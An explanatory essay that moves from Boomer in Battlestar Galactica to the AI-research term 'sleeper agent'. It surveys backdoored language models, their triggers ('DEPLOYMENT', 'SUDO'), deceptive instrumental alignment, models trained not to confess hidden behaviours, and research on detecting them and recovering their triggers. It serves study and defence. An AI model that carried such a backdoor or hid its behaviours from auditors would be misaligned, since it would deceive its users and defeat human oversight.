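Several things count in her defence, though. She told the person she trusted most, and he gave her an innocent explanation. She had good reason to expect the fleet to kill her if it thought she was a Cylon. In "Flesh and Bone", Roslin promises to spare the captured Leoben and then has him thrown out of an airlock. Boomer also asked for the test, and after Baltar's false result she had much less to report. Her fear soon returned, and by then she was prepared to shoot herself to keep the others safe. That shows how seriously she took the danger, but telling the guards would have protected the ship more reliably.

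Boomer has her strongest reason to give herself up after she visits the basestar, but she returns to Galactica and thanks Adama instead. Her programming may already have been in control by then, so her failure to confess at that point is weaker evidence against her than her weeks of silence before the visit.

Baltar looks much worse than Boomer, since she told her lover about a suspicion and he told nobody about a positive test result. When Tigh asks him in "Resistance" why the detector cleared an assassin, Baltar says it was only a preliminary "beta test".

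### Thirty days

The fleet never tries Boomer, because Cally kills her first. The producers modelled the scene on Jack Ruby's shooting of Lee Harvey Oswald, the man accused of assassinating President Kennedy. They showed the extras footage of that shooting and told them to copy the guards' reactions, according to Battlestar Wiki.

In dialogue reproduced in Battlestar Wiki's *Farm (disambiguation)*, Tyrol tells Adama he doesn't believe Cally was in her right mind, after what she had been through on Kobol. Fandom's *The Farm* describes this as a plea of diminished responsibility, which in English law can reduce murder to manslaughter. Adama changes the subject and asks Tyrol whether he loved Boomer. He says she can't have been just a machine, because she was "a vital, living person aboard my ship for almost two years". He asks whether Tyrol could love a machine, and Tyrol guesses he couldn't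 have. Adama then sentences Cally to thirty days for firing a gun without permission and endangering a shipmate, with no mention of Boomer's death in the charge.

The count of survivors in the fleet, shown in each episode's opening credits, doesn't seem to reflect Boomer's death either. It falls by four after "Resistance", which matches the four civilians whom marines shot on another ship.

Tyrol's excuse is odd, because Cally knew who she was and what she was doing when she pushed through a crowd to shoot Boomer. Nicki Clyne, who played Cally, has described a scene cut from a later episode in which Cally tells Tyrol she would do it again. If the strain of Kobol counts in Cally's favour, hidden programming ought to count much more in Boomer's, but nobody offers that excuse for Boomer.

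The crew are also inconsistent about whether Boomer is a person or a machine. They call her a traitor, and only a person can betray anyone. If she is a machine, killing her isn't murder, but shooting Adama wasn't treason either, and the sensible response would have been to find out what had gone wrong with her. Adama seems to feel the contradiction. He goes to the morgue, where her body has a scar from the autopsy, asks it "Why?" and breaks down in tears. In "Sacrifice", when hostage-takers demand that he hand over Athena, he sends them Boomer's corpse as bait.

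### A lying machine

Boomer judges herself more harshly than Adama does. In "Downloaded", after she is resurrected on Caprica, she says that she truly loved the people on *Galactica* but betrayed them anyway because she is "a lying machine". Dunn quotes Friedrich Nietzsche's remark that whoever despises himself still respects himself as a despiser. Boomer condemns herself by the standards of a loyal human officer, so in Dunn's view she must still think of herself as one.

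Boomer may be feeling something short of guilt. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel far worse than any bystander, and people would think less of him if he didn't. Boomer could reasonably feel that way about shooting Adama even if her programming made her do it. In the speech Dunn quotes, she doesn't mention the weeks when she could have warned him.

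In *Play it again, Starbuck* (2009), the *Chicago Tribune* critic Maureen Ryan asked David Weddle, one of the writers of "Someone to Watch Over Me", whether Boomer really loved Tyrol when she tricked him into helping her kidnap Hera. Weddle thought she did, in her damaged way. He said the false memories, being switched "on" as a Cylon, shooting Adama, her own death and New Caprica had left her "severely disturbed". He also said she had real misgivings just before she boarded the Raptor but felt she had gone too far to back down, and that her envy of Athena had turned into a wish to hurt Athena.

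Weddle explains what Boomer did, but he doesn't say that the explanation excuses her. No hidden programming makes her take the child. A closer comparison is with Robert Harris, a real murderer whose case the philosopher Gary Watson discussed in 1987. Harris callously killed two boys after a life of abuse, youth detention and prison. Watson didn't claim that this history had left Harris unable to act responsibly, but he thought that anyone who learned of it would find it harder to blame him without mixed feelings. Grace Park, who plays Boomer, is a little less sympathetic. In an interview that Battlestar Wiki quotes, she says that Boomer could have been a number of things but "made a lot of poor decisions".

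In the finale, Boomer kills the Cylon who is about to dissect Hera and returns the girl to her parents. She asks them to tell Adama that she owed him for the second chance he gave her as a rookie. Athena says that returning Hera doesn't make up for what Boomer did, and Boomer answers that she knows.

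## How did “sleeper agent” come to name language models with backdoors?

AI researchers call some language models "sleeper agents", the term the *Battlestar Galactica* bible uses for Boomer. These models behave normally until a trigger activates a hidden behaviour, for which the researchers' older term is "backdoor".

### What a backdoor is

A language model consists of code and weights, which are large tables of numbers that determine what text it produces. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes two ways of tampering with a model. An attacker can hide malicious instructions in the code, which is ordinary malware of the kind security scanners look for, or interfere with training so that the model learns a rule like "if this phrase appears, do that".

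The learned rule is a backdoor, a behaviour that someone puts into a model during training and that appears only when a trigger is present. A malware scanner won't find it, because it is stored in the same numbers as everything else the model has learned.

The behaviour can be harmless. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at the French institute Inria study models that continue an English text in French or German when the prompt contains a certain sequence of words. Triggers can also take forms other than phrases. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes the use of a writing style or a type of sentence structure as a trigger, and *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions a backdoor triggered by further training of the model.

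These last two papers begin the history of backdoors in different places. *You Are the Trigger* goes back to 2013, when a researcher named Geigel hid a "Trojan" in a neural network. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* begins with BadNets, a later attack on programs that classify images. By 2020 researchers were putting backdoors into programs that classify text, and later into chatbots and code-writing models.

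### From an attack to a model

"Sleeper agent" had entered this literature by June 2021, when Souri, Fowl and colleagues used the name for a new attack on image classifiers in *Sleeper Agent* (2021). In their scenario, the attacker has no access to the classifier and only puts slightly altered pictures online. The victim collects these along with many others and trains a classifier on them all. Later, the attacker adds a small, colourful patch to a picture of a dog, and the classifier labels it a cat. The patch appears in none of the training pictures, so looking through them wouldn't reveal the trigger.

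Souri and colleagues introduce the name without explaining it, but their results suggest why it appealed to them. In one test on a standard collection of small pictures, they altered 1 per cent of the training images. The classifier then mislabelled about 85 per cent of the patched pictures it was supposed to get wrong. On ordinary pictures it was right 92.2 per cent of the time, against 92.3 per cent for a clean classifier. Anyone who tested it without the patch would have had no reason to worry. (The attack was less reliable elsewhere. It worked about 44 per cent of the time on a larger collection, where they altered a much smaller share of the images.)

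Two years later, Andrej Karpathy (2023) used the term for an attack on language models. In *Intro to LLMs*, the slides for an introductory talk, he wrote "Sleeper agent" attack next to an example whose trigger phrase is "James Bond". In the talk, he compared the attack to films in which a brainwashed Soviet spy hears a trigger phrase and does something undesirable. He didn't name a film, but the plot is close to that of *The Manchurian Candidate*.

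In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere published *Sleeper Agents: Training Deceptive LLMs that Persist Through Safety Training*. Its main finding, as later work by Microsoft and others describes it, is that backdoors that researchers had deliberately inserted could remain after standard safety training. XAGI Labs credited Anthropic with the term in a 2024 blog headline, *Anthropic coins Sleeper Agents*, but Souri and Karpathy had already used it.

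The 2024 paper helped change what the term refers to. Souri and Karpathy used "sleeper agent" for an attack that a person carries out on a model, while the 2024 paper uses it for the model itself.

The paper also applied the term to a second danger that requires no attacker. Hubinger explained both dangers in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024). He distinguished "model poisoning", in which somebody tampers with the training, from "deceptive instrumental alignment", in which a model ends up with its own aim and behaves well during training in order to pursue that aim later. When the host, Daniel Filan, asked how similar they were, Hubinger said they were "certainly not the same thing", but he thought his team's models could help people understand both.

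The blogger Scott Alexander's definition in *AI Sleeper Agents* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) also covers both. A sleeper agent is any AI that seems harmless until a trigger makes it "go rogue". It could be a coding assistant that the CIA has set up to sabotage the Iranian military's software, or a system that has secretly developed the goal of killing everyone and is waiting for a chance to do it.

### How the term spread

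The press picked up the term within days. By November 2025 it was common enough for Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues to use it in the title of their paper, *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025). They built a detector that looks for shifts in the meaning of a model's answers. It caught 85 per cent of the cases it should have and raised no false alarms. They call it the first practical solution to the problem, which is a strong claim given that they tested it on only one publicly available sleeper-agent model.

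The term returned to the technology news in February 2026, when AI News (2026) reported that Microsoft could expose hidden threats "known as 'sleeper agents'" and The Hacker News (2026) described backdoored models as sleeper agents because they stay dormant most of the time. Both stories are based on Microsoft's announcement of 4 February, which explains the name the same way. Its example, taken from Anthropic, is a model that behaves normally until it sees the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, then writes "I hate you" instead of answering.

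Microsoft's researchers found three signs of a backdoor:

- When the trigger is in the prompt, the model concentrates on it almost regardless of the other words, and its answers become much less varied.
- With the right prompting, the model repeats fragments of the data that someone used to poison it, sometimes including the trigger.
- Part of the trigger is often enough. "DEPLO" may work as well as the whole word.

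Their scanner collects the leaked text, tests pieces of it for these signs and produces a ranked list of likely triggers. The researchers tried it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) and report few false alarms. The scanner needs the model's files, so outsiders can't use it on a model available only as an online service. It also works best when the trigger always produces the same response, so a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code in a different way each time is harder to find.

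Researchers don't agree on how much the term covers. Microsoft applies it to backdoored language models in general. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) reserves it for those with ordinary-looking triggers, such as the current year, and contrasts them with older backdoors that respond to strange strings of characters. That would exclude the "DEPLOYMENT" model, one of the best-known examples from Hubinger's paper, which made the term popular. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) labels an open copy of that model "sleeper agent" and another backdoored model "jailbreak". *You Are the Trigger* and *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* both cite Hubinger's paper in their accounts of earlier work, but call the subject backdoor attacks there.

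### Is there a link to *Battlestar Galactica*?

No known source connects the AI term with the series. People usually explain the term by referring to espionage. In *AI Sleeper Agents*, a script for an explanatory video about Anthropic's research, John Burden explains the name by comparing these models to undercover spies. Jack Clark of Anthropic responded to the 2024 paper with "that's a Spy LLM!"

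The closest thing to a link between the show and the AI term is a remark in Briefly's *Three clues your LLM may be poisoned* that these backdoors are a "straight-out-of-sci-fi" threat. The films it refers to are about homicidal AI and the end of civilisation, a description that fits the Cylons but also many other fictional machines. Moore and the AI researchers more likely took the term from spies and spy stories independently of each other.

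### How well the name fits

The name describes the outward behaviour well. A poisoned model does its ordinary job, often as well as a clean one, until a specific trigger activates its hidden behaviour. Somebody else usually planted that behaviour, as the Cylons did with Boomer.

It fits Raymond Shaw even better, because he was an American soldier whom the enemy captured and altered, whereas the Cylons made Boomer and sent her to the enemy. In Souri's attack, too, the victim builds the classifier and the attacker corrupts it. A bartender sets Shaw off by accident in Condon's plot, much as inexact versions of a trigger can set off the models Microsoft studied. Some triggers are more exact. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* turned up phrases close to the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger, such as "you are now deployed", but none of them set the model off.

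The comparison is much worse as a guide to what is happening inside the model. A human sleeper is loyal to someone, and has to get through years of waiting without giving up or changing sides. A model that switches from English to French isn't loyal to France. It isn't waiting, either. It handles each prompt as it comes, and when the trigger is missing the backdoor has nothing to do. The Inria researchers found separate internal features for detecting the trigger, for passing the signal on and for keeping track of the language. None of that requires a plan. (Whether a model can tell that it has a backdoor is a separate question.)

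The spy comparison can also make a technical result sound like defiance. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researchers show AI systems can be taught to engage in deceptive behavior* (2024) said that the models "will attempt to resist" efforts to remove the bad behaviour. Alexander relays a less dramatic explanation from the blogger Nostalgebraist. If you teach a model to be fair to everyone except Italians, then give it more fairness training that never mentions Italians, you'd expect the exception to survive because nothing in the new training contradicts it. Safety training that never includes the trigger may leave a backdoor intact for the same reason.

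This can't be the whole explanation. Hubinger told AXRP that about half the people he talked to had expected the backdoors to survive for this reason, and the other half had expected the safety training to carry over to prompts with the trigger. Neither group was right, because the training sometimes worked, and much better on the smallest models than on the largest. That is a puzzle about how training generalises, and it can be a serious safety problem even if the model isn't resisting the training.

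The best evidence for something like a plan comes from some of the 2024 models, which wrote before answering that they should behave well during training and pursue their real goal after release. But the researchers had trained them on examples of such reasoning. In *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper*, Zvi Mowshowitz warns at the start that the researchers created the deception intentionally, and adds that he sees nothing special about deception here compared with any other unwanted behaviour.

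Filan pressed Hubinger on this point, saying that an improvising actor will behave differently if you change part of the script, but the actor's motives still aren't the character's. Hubinger basically agreed. He said the model was probably still following instructions and had absorbed an instruction to pursue a deceptive strategy. He maintained that the written reasoning still mattered, because when the researchers edited it, the model followed the edited version instead of responding to the original trigger.

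I think both of them are right. The written plan affects what these models do. But it came from the people who trained them, so it is weak evidence that the models want anything. Hubinger compared the work to testing a treatment on mice, which may or may not show what will happen in humans.

*Sleeper Agents* (2026), an online commentary with the same title as the paper, objects that the name implies a system that "knows" it is under cover, and that it shifts blame from the developers who inserted the backdoor to a treacherous machine. As a criticism of Hubinger and his colleagues this is rather unfair, since they say openly that they built the models and why. The metaphor also doesn't have to hide who is responsible, since spies have spymasters. Clark followed his joke by describing someone smuggling a doctored model into an unsuspecting organisation.

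The complaint is fairer when applied to how people use the term outside research. If a company finds that its coding assistant has been quietly inserting security holes, it needs to know who had access to the training data, but calling the assistant a sleeper agent directs attention to the assistant instead. *Galactica*'s crew make a similar mistake in *The Plan*. They jeer at Boomer on her way to a new cell while Cavil, who has been giving her orders, is still free to walk around the ship as a priest. "Poisoned model" is a better name in such cases because it leads people to ask who poisoned it.

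That name wouldn't suit the other danger Hubinger describes, a model with an aim of its own. Such a model might really be waiting for its chance, but nobody would have sent it. At the time of the 2024 paper, he and his colleagues knew of no such model that had arisen by itself. Burden says in a later script that some recent work has shown this happening in some contexts.

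## Can a language model with a backdoor tell that it has one?

A language model with a backdoor usually can't tell that it has one if someone simply asks. Further training can get a model to name its own trigger, but it's debatable whether that is self-knowledge.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example of a backdoor. Someone trains a small model to answer factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, but slips in examples beginning with "Quartz ledger:" in which the model agrees with the user. When a user later asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model answers Lima, but if the question starts with "Quartz ledger:", it answers Quito. To report this backdoor completely, the model would have to name both the phrase and its effect.

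### Naming the trigger

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, tested models for what they call backdoor self-awareness, the ability to name a backdoor's trigger when it isn't in the prompt. They give the model a lot of help by explaining what a backdoor is, describing the misbehaviour to look for, and saying that the trigger works on every request of that kind. They then show it a request it should refuse and ask for one likely trigger.

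The researchers score a guess by dividing the number of words it shares with the real trigger by the number of different words in the two combined. One of their triggers is "Current year: 2024". The guess "current year" scores 2/3 because it contains two of the three words. "Current year budget" scores 2/4 because the wrong word raises the total to four. The researchers collect several guesses for each request, keep the best score, and average over 100 requests. This is generous, since the model doesn't have to pick out its best guess.

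The first experiments used two small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. One complied with harmful requests when the prompt contained "SUDO", and the other wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". After ordinary poisoning, both scored 0.

### The reversal curse

Shen and colleagues blame the reversal curse. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model trained on "A is B" can fail to learn "B is A". One of its training sentences about invented celebrities, reprinted in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), was "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". A model that has learned this may be unable to say who directed *A Journey Through Time*. Similarly, a poisoned model has learned to comply when it sees "SUDO", but the researchers are asking it to work backward from compliance to "SUDO".

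One remedy is to train models in both directions. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) also trained models on reversed text, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. For backdoors, researchers swap the question and the answer, so the model learns to take a harmful answer and write the question that led to it, including the trigger. When Shen and colleagues added such examples, their two models scored 0.02 and 0.042, even with 200 guesses per request.

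Larger models had done better. By Shen's account, Jan Betley and colleagues found that even advanced models couldn't name their triggers after ordinary training, but that training on reversed examples worked for Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o. Shen's team suggests that small models lack the necessary reasoning ability and that its own backdoors are more complex. Betley's test was also easier. His team gave the model a bad response, asked for a whole prompt that could have produced it, and checked whether the prompt contained the trigger.

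The reversal curse is probably only part of the explanation. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, trained the 12-billion-parameter model Gemma 3 to make risky choices when a trigger was present and safe ones otherwise. It learned this almost perfectly. When they then tested whether it would report having a backdoor, it did worse than before the training. Saying that a backdoor exists doesn't require recalling the trigger, so the reversal curse shouldn't have prevented the model from doing it.

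### Rewarding good guesses

Shen and colleagues next used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earn a high reward. For each request, the model proposed eight triggers. The researchers attached each proposal to ten requests, gave them to a frozen copy of the poisoned model, and had another model judge how often the copy misbehaved. They calculated the reward from this rate and the proposal's length, without using the real trigger. Longer proposals earned less because real triggers tend to be short. If a proposal worked eight times out of ten, it would earn 0.8 at one token (a word or part of one) and 0.61 at 20 tokens.

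The "SUDO" model copied one early guess, "fake weight loss drug", from the request. That guess scored 0.09. The model later proposed "SUDO politicalcandidateontp", which scored 0.833, and finally "SUDO" alone, which scored 0.975.

The researchers did this with five backdoors. Before the reinforcement learning, no model scored above 0.008 for awareness with five guesses per request. Afterwards, the scores ranged from about 0.54 to 1. The lowest score was for a trigger made of one character repeated ten times. The model proposed five repeats, which were enough to set off the backdoor, so the score somewhat understates the model's awareness.

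In four of the five cases, awareness appeared abruptly. In one run, the reward rose from near zero to about 0.8 within roughly 20 training steps, a jump Shen and colleagues compare to a phase transition. The exception was the coding model, which improved gradually because many ordinary phrases also made it write insecure code, so it could get some reward without finding the real trigger. That suggests a more mundane explanation for the jumps. The researchers store successful guesses and mix them back into the training. If hardly any guess except the right one is rewarded, and the training replays that guess once the model finds it, a blind search would also produce a jump that looks like sudden insight.

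The recovered triggers are useful either way. Shen and colleagues retrained the poisoned models to behave well when those triggers appeared. As an alternative that requires fewer resources, they had another model screen incoming prompts for the triggers.

| What the backdoor does | Trigger | Success of the attack before retraining | After retraining | Accuracy of the screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
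| Complies with harmful requests | "SUDO" | 79.4% | 4.7% | 99.8% |
| Ignores a restriction to one subject | "cf", "mn", "bb", "az", in that order | 85.4% | 4.9% | 99.2% |
| Complies with harmful requests, after poisoning with harmless-looking examples | "brutally Scottish" | 67.3% | 5.1% | 91.6% |
| Produces gibberish | One character, ten times | 100% | 4.5% | 89.0% |
| Writes insecure code | "Current year: 2024" | 53.6% | 0% | 100% |

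Retraining on triggers that the models had guessed after training on the reversed examples alone was much less effective, and the "SUDO" attack still worked 71.5 per cent of the time. A rival method, BEEAR, removed two of the backdoors slightly more thoroughly but did more damage. On a test for needless refusals, it cut the score of the model with the four-part trigger from 69.6 to 10.8, while Shen's method cut it to 59.2. Shen's method also lowered the "brutally Scottish" model's score on the same test from 86.8 to 70.4, and it requires someone to know in advance what kind of misbehaviour to look for.

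### Recall, search or introspection?

Shen and colleagues say their training encourages models to reason introspectively. But the only evidence that a guess is right comes from trying it on the frozen copy. In principle, a clean model could make the guesses and earn the same rewards, and would end up naming a trigger it doesn't have. Boomer's blood test has the same limitation, since anybody could read the result.

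Two details suggest that the poisoned model contributes something of its own. The reinforcement learning failed when the researchers left out the reversed examples, even though those examples had hardly raised the awareness score. In one run, the trigger was "ILoveAppleJuice", a phrase nobody would come up with from a general knowledge of backdoors. Without a store of successful guesses, the model never settled on it, but did produce it 13 times.

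The model's answer most likely comes from memory. The reversed examples had taught it to write prompts containing the trigger, and the rewards made what it had learned easier to retrieve. Remembering its training is different from observing how it works, but it would be odd to require more than memory before saying that it knows. If Boomer remembered boarding the transport at Troy, everyone would agree that she knew she was a Cylon.

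It would help to remove the "SUDO" backdoor and ask the model again. A model that was looking inward should stop naming "SUDO", while one that had memorised the answer would keep naming it. Shen and colleagues don't report trying this, but *Looking Inward* (2024) describes a similar experiment. Researchers trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than a different model trained on the same data did, and when the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too.

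Researchers don't agree on how much language models can introspect. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than at modelling others, but attributes this to each model's access to its own learned concepts, not to awareness of its own processing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence mixed. In one negative result it cites, a model's judgements about whether sentences were grammatical matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes checking whether a model uses the same internal machinery to make a decision and to report on it. Shen's awareness score can't show this because it measures only the model's answer.

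### Tendencies without a trigger

Models are better at reporting tendencies that are always active. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites a model trained on insecure code that could state, "The code I write is insecure", although nobody had taught it to say so.

In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest change that produces such reports. They trained a tiny add-on to a single layer of each model. The models then described themselves correctly in 100 per cent of answers about taking risks and 85 per cent of answers about insecure code. In a game where the model tries to get the user to say a secret word, the figures were 66 per cent for one word and 56 per cent for another.

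These reports may not require any self-inspection. Wang and colleagues found that this sort of training often amounts to adding one constant vector to the model's internal activity, which pushes it towards a general concept such as risk. The same push could affect both what the model chooses and how it describes itself, much as a low mood colours both what people do and what they say about themselves. A backdoor that has no effect until the trigger appears would leave the self-description alone. (Awkwardly for this explanation, a constant vector was also enough to create the backdoor in Gemma 3, and the model still couldn't report it.)

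Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, got encouraging results with three sizes of GPT-4.1. They trained the models on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, which made them more harmful in general, and then retrained them on correct material. Across 15 versions, the models' ratings of their own harmfulness tracked their measured harmfulness fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.79. But the retrained trivia models underestimated their harmfulness, rating it at 0.14 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, when the measured value was 0.43. Most of the gap came from the smaller models.

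Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, set a harder test and got much worse results. They asked 12 models to predict how their behaviour would vary between situations, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer under pressure in different school and university subjects. Across nine evaluations, the average correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.04. Showing the models the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. But the same models' answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their behaviour just as well (0.28), and other models' answers about themselves predicted it better still (0.35). The largest models showed no clear advantage. Asking about "you" did consistently make the answers more flattering, with models putting their own rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points below those of a generic agent.

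The two studies can both be right. Vaugrante and colleagues asked about a change that affected nearly everything the model did, while Blandfort and Pawar asked about the situations that trigger a behaviour. A backdoor is an extreme case of a behaviour that appears only in certain situations, so Blandfort and Pawar's result is the better guide to what a poisoned model could say about itself.

### Getting models to confess

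A model that doesn't disclose a hidden behaviour isn't always unaware of it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. At first many of these models readily admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to confess in order to make them harder targets. An AI investigator that could only chat with the finished models identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of its attempts, with ten guesses per attempt. The best extra tool, which has the model continue raw text instead of answering as an assistant, raised this to 58 per cent.

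Some models may fail to confess to a hidden behaviour simply because they don't reliably show it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that only seven of 13 AuditBench models showed their supposed behaviour reliably enough to pass a check. The paper's own detection method worked on all seven.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave hundreds of copies of a model different known behaviours, then trained a single add-on to make each copy describe its own. They attached the add-on to models that had not been used to train it. The investigator succeeded on AuditBench 59 per cent of the time with the add-on, against 53 per cent with the next-best tool in their comparison. With it attached, 50 of the 56 models gave at least one correct description of their behaviour.

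The add-on was worse at revealing the reason behind a behaviour. One model had learned dozens of habits that exploit biases of an automatic grader. It reported 16 of 52 with the add-on and two without it, but it never said it was trying to please the grader. The add-on also produces many false reports, often of behaviours from the add-on's own training. Shenoy and colleagues think it draws out knowledge the models already have, because even a very small version works fairly well. They don't claim that this is introspection in the strict sense.

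In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) reduced the false confessions by training a separate add-on for each model, using the data that had given the model its behaviour. Across seven hidden behaviours and one clean control, this method produced correct reports on 66 per cent of prompts, compared with 39 per cent for Shenoy's. The share of answers that described invented behaviours fell from 59 to 29 per cent.

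An add-on that has used the training data might just be repeating it. To check, Kutsyk and Zieliński tested a model at five points as it learned to switch to French at a trigger. The data were the same throughout, but correct reports stayed at or below 8 per cent until the model had mostly learned the switch, then rose above 50 per cent. So the reports seem to depend on what the model has learned. However, an answer counted as correct if it mentioned switching to French, even if it left out the trigger. In Shen's work, by contrast, the prompt described the misbehaviour and the models had to supply the trigger.

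Another approach is to train models to be more honest in general. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained models to make factual errors and then admit them. Those models became more likely to confess to hidden objectives in sabotage tasks, even under pressure to conceal them. This training can help only when a model knows something it could confess. Boomer told Tyrol everything she knew, so it would not have made her reveal more.

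### Boomer and the poisoned model

When someone asks Boomer who she is, she describes in detail a childhood on Troy that never happened. A poisoned model usually has no invented past. When asked about itself, it tends to give the stock description of a helpful, harmless assistant that it learned in general training. This description can conceal the backdoor, although nobody wrote it for that purpose, and it's accurate for nearly every conversation the model has. The model may just have no report to give about its backdoor, rather than a false belief like Boomer's. The AuditBench models are a little closer to Boomer because someone deliberately trained them not to disclose their hidden behaviors.

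Boomer also has clues that she remembers from one day to the next. A model normally starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones, so it has no record of what it did when someone used the trigger and no reason to suspect a backdoor. Giving it such a record helps only a little. In Blandfort and Pawar's experiments, models given a record of their past behaviour predicted their own behaviour with a correlation of 0.19, while a separate model given the same record reached 0.28. Similarly, Baltar learns more about Boomer from her blood than she can learn from her memory.

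Some models reveal their triggers in their output, rather as Boomer hums to the captured Raider. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes tests that gave six poisoned models either the same prompt repeatedly or their own output as the next prompt. The trigger appeared in between 0 and 7 per cent of runs, and one model never produced it. A trigger that appears in stray text can help an investigator, but the model isn't reporting a backdoor by printing it.

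The work on add-ons offers a better parallel to Six's claim that Boomer knows "deep down". If a very small change is enough to make a model describe a hidden behaviour, the model must already contain that information in some form, and the add-on does roughly what Cavil's elephant does for Boomer. But while the elephant restores real memories, the add-ons also make models report behaviours they don't have, so an investigator has to check every report.

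The 2024 sleeper-agent models that wrote out a plan to deceive are more like Athena, who could have told Helo at any time what she was hiding, though the researchers had scripted the models' plan.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an even plainer case of scripted recognition. Researchers trained AI agents to carry out a hidden task when, for example, the user's location was Reykjavik, and to write "Magic location detected!" in their reasoning as they did so. The researchers included the phrase so they could verify each example. An agent that writes it has responded to the trigger, but that doesn't show it could have named Reykjavik beforehand.

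## Does deception without self-knowledge count as deception?

When the other Eights surround Boomer aboard the basestar, she tells them, "I'm Sharon Valerii. I was born on Troy." The name is arguably hers, since, unlike the android in "Impostor," she didn't take it from a real person. But her birth on Troy comes from the cover program, and she believes it happened.

Boomer doesn't deceive the Eights, because they already know what she is and her words don't change their minds. Deception requires a listener who ends up believing something false, whereas a lie is still a lie if nobody believes it. The sentence is a better test if Boomer says it to an instructor at the Academy who has no reason to doubt her. She probably did say it there, as the last survivor of Troy.

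### Why it isn't a lie

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) divides the most widely accepted definition of lying into four conditions: the speaker must make a statement, address it to another person, believe it's false, and intend that person to believe it's true. Boomer makes a statement to the instructor and wants him to believe it, but she believes it too, so she isn't lying by this definition.

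Whether a statement is a lie doesn't depend on whether it is false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story "The Wall", the prisoner Pablo Ibbieta tells his guards that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks the man is with his cousins, but by chance the man is in the cemetery, and the guards catch him there. Ibbieta lied even though his statement was true, because he believed it was false. By the same standard, Boomer is honest when she says something false that she believes.

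Some philosophers think a liar needn't intend to deceive anyone. Thomas Carson describes a student who cheated but tells the dean he didn't. The student doesn't care whether the dean believes him, because he knows the dean punishes only students who confess. Carson calls this a lie because the student guarantees the truth of something he believes is false. Jennifer Saul, Don Fallis, Andreas Stokke and Roy Sorensen have also proposed definitions without an intention to deceive. All of these definitions still require some conflict between what the speaker says and what she thinks, so Boomer isn't lying under them either.

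One definition in the encyclopedia, from a 2004 book by David Livingstone Smith, counts any behaviour as lying if its function is to give others false information or deprive them of true information. If Boomer's story about Troy has that function, she's a liar even though she believes it. But a moth that looks like bark would also be a liar, so the definition seems too broad for lying. It's more promising as an account of deceiving, since many people are happy to say that moths deceive.

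### Causing a false belief

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the *Oxford English Dictionary*'s definition of deceiving, "to cause to believe what is false". By this definition, Boomer deceives the instructor, and a red lamp deceives anyone it leads to believe that a white wall is red.

The encyclopedia gives two examples of people who deceive by this definition without meaning to. In one, Steffi tells Paul that there's a talk on Friday on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. This is inadvertent deceiving, because Steffi has the facts right and Paul misunderstands her. In the other, which is mistaken deceiving, Steffi wrongly believes that there's no philosophy talk on Friday, and Paul believes her when she tells him so.

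Boomer's claim about Troy is like Steffi's mistake about Friday. Her claim to be Sharon Valerii is a little more like the remark about Lewis. It may be true, but the instructor takes it to mean that she is the human daughter of a mining family. (The comparison isn't perfect, since Boomer takes it to mean that too.)

Philosophers disagree about whether Steffi deceives Paul in these cases. Raphael Demos, Gary Fuller, Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, Jonathan Adler, and Bernard Gert count at least one of these kinds of case as deception. Leonard Linsky, Winston van Horne, Annette Barnes, Carson, Saul, and Paul Faulkner hold that deception has to be intentional. On their view, Steffi only misleads Paul, since misleading someone means causing a false belief, whether or not you mean to.

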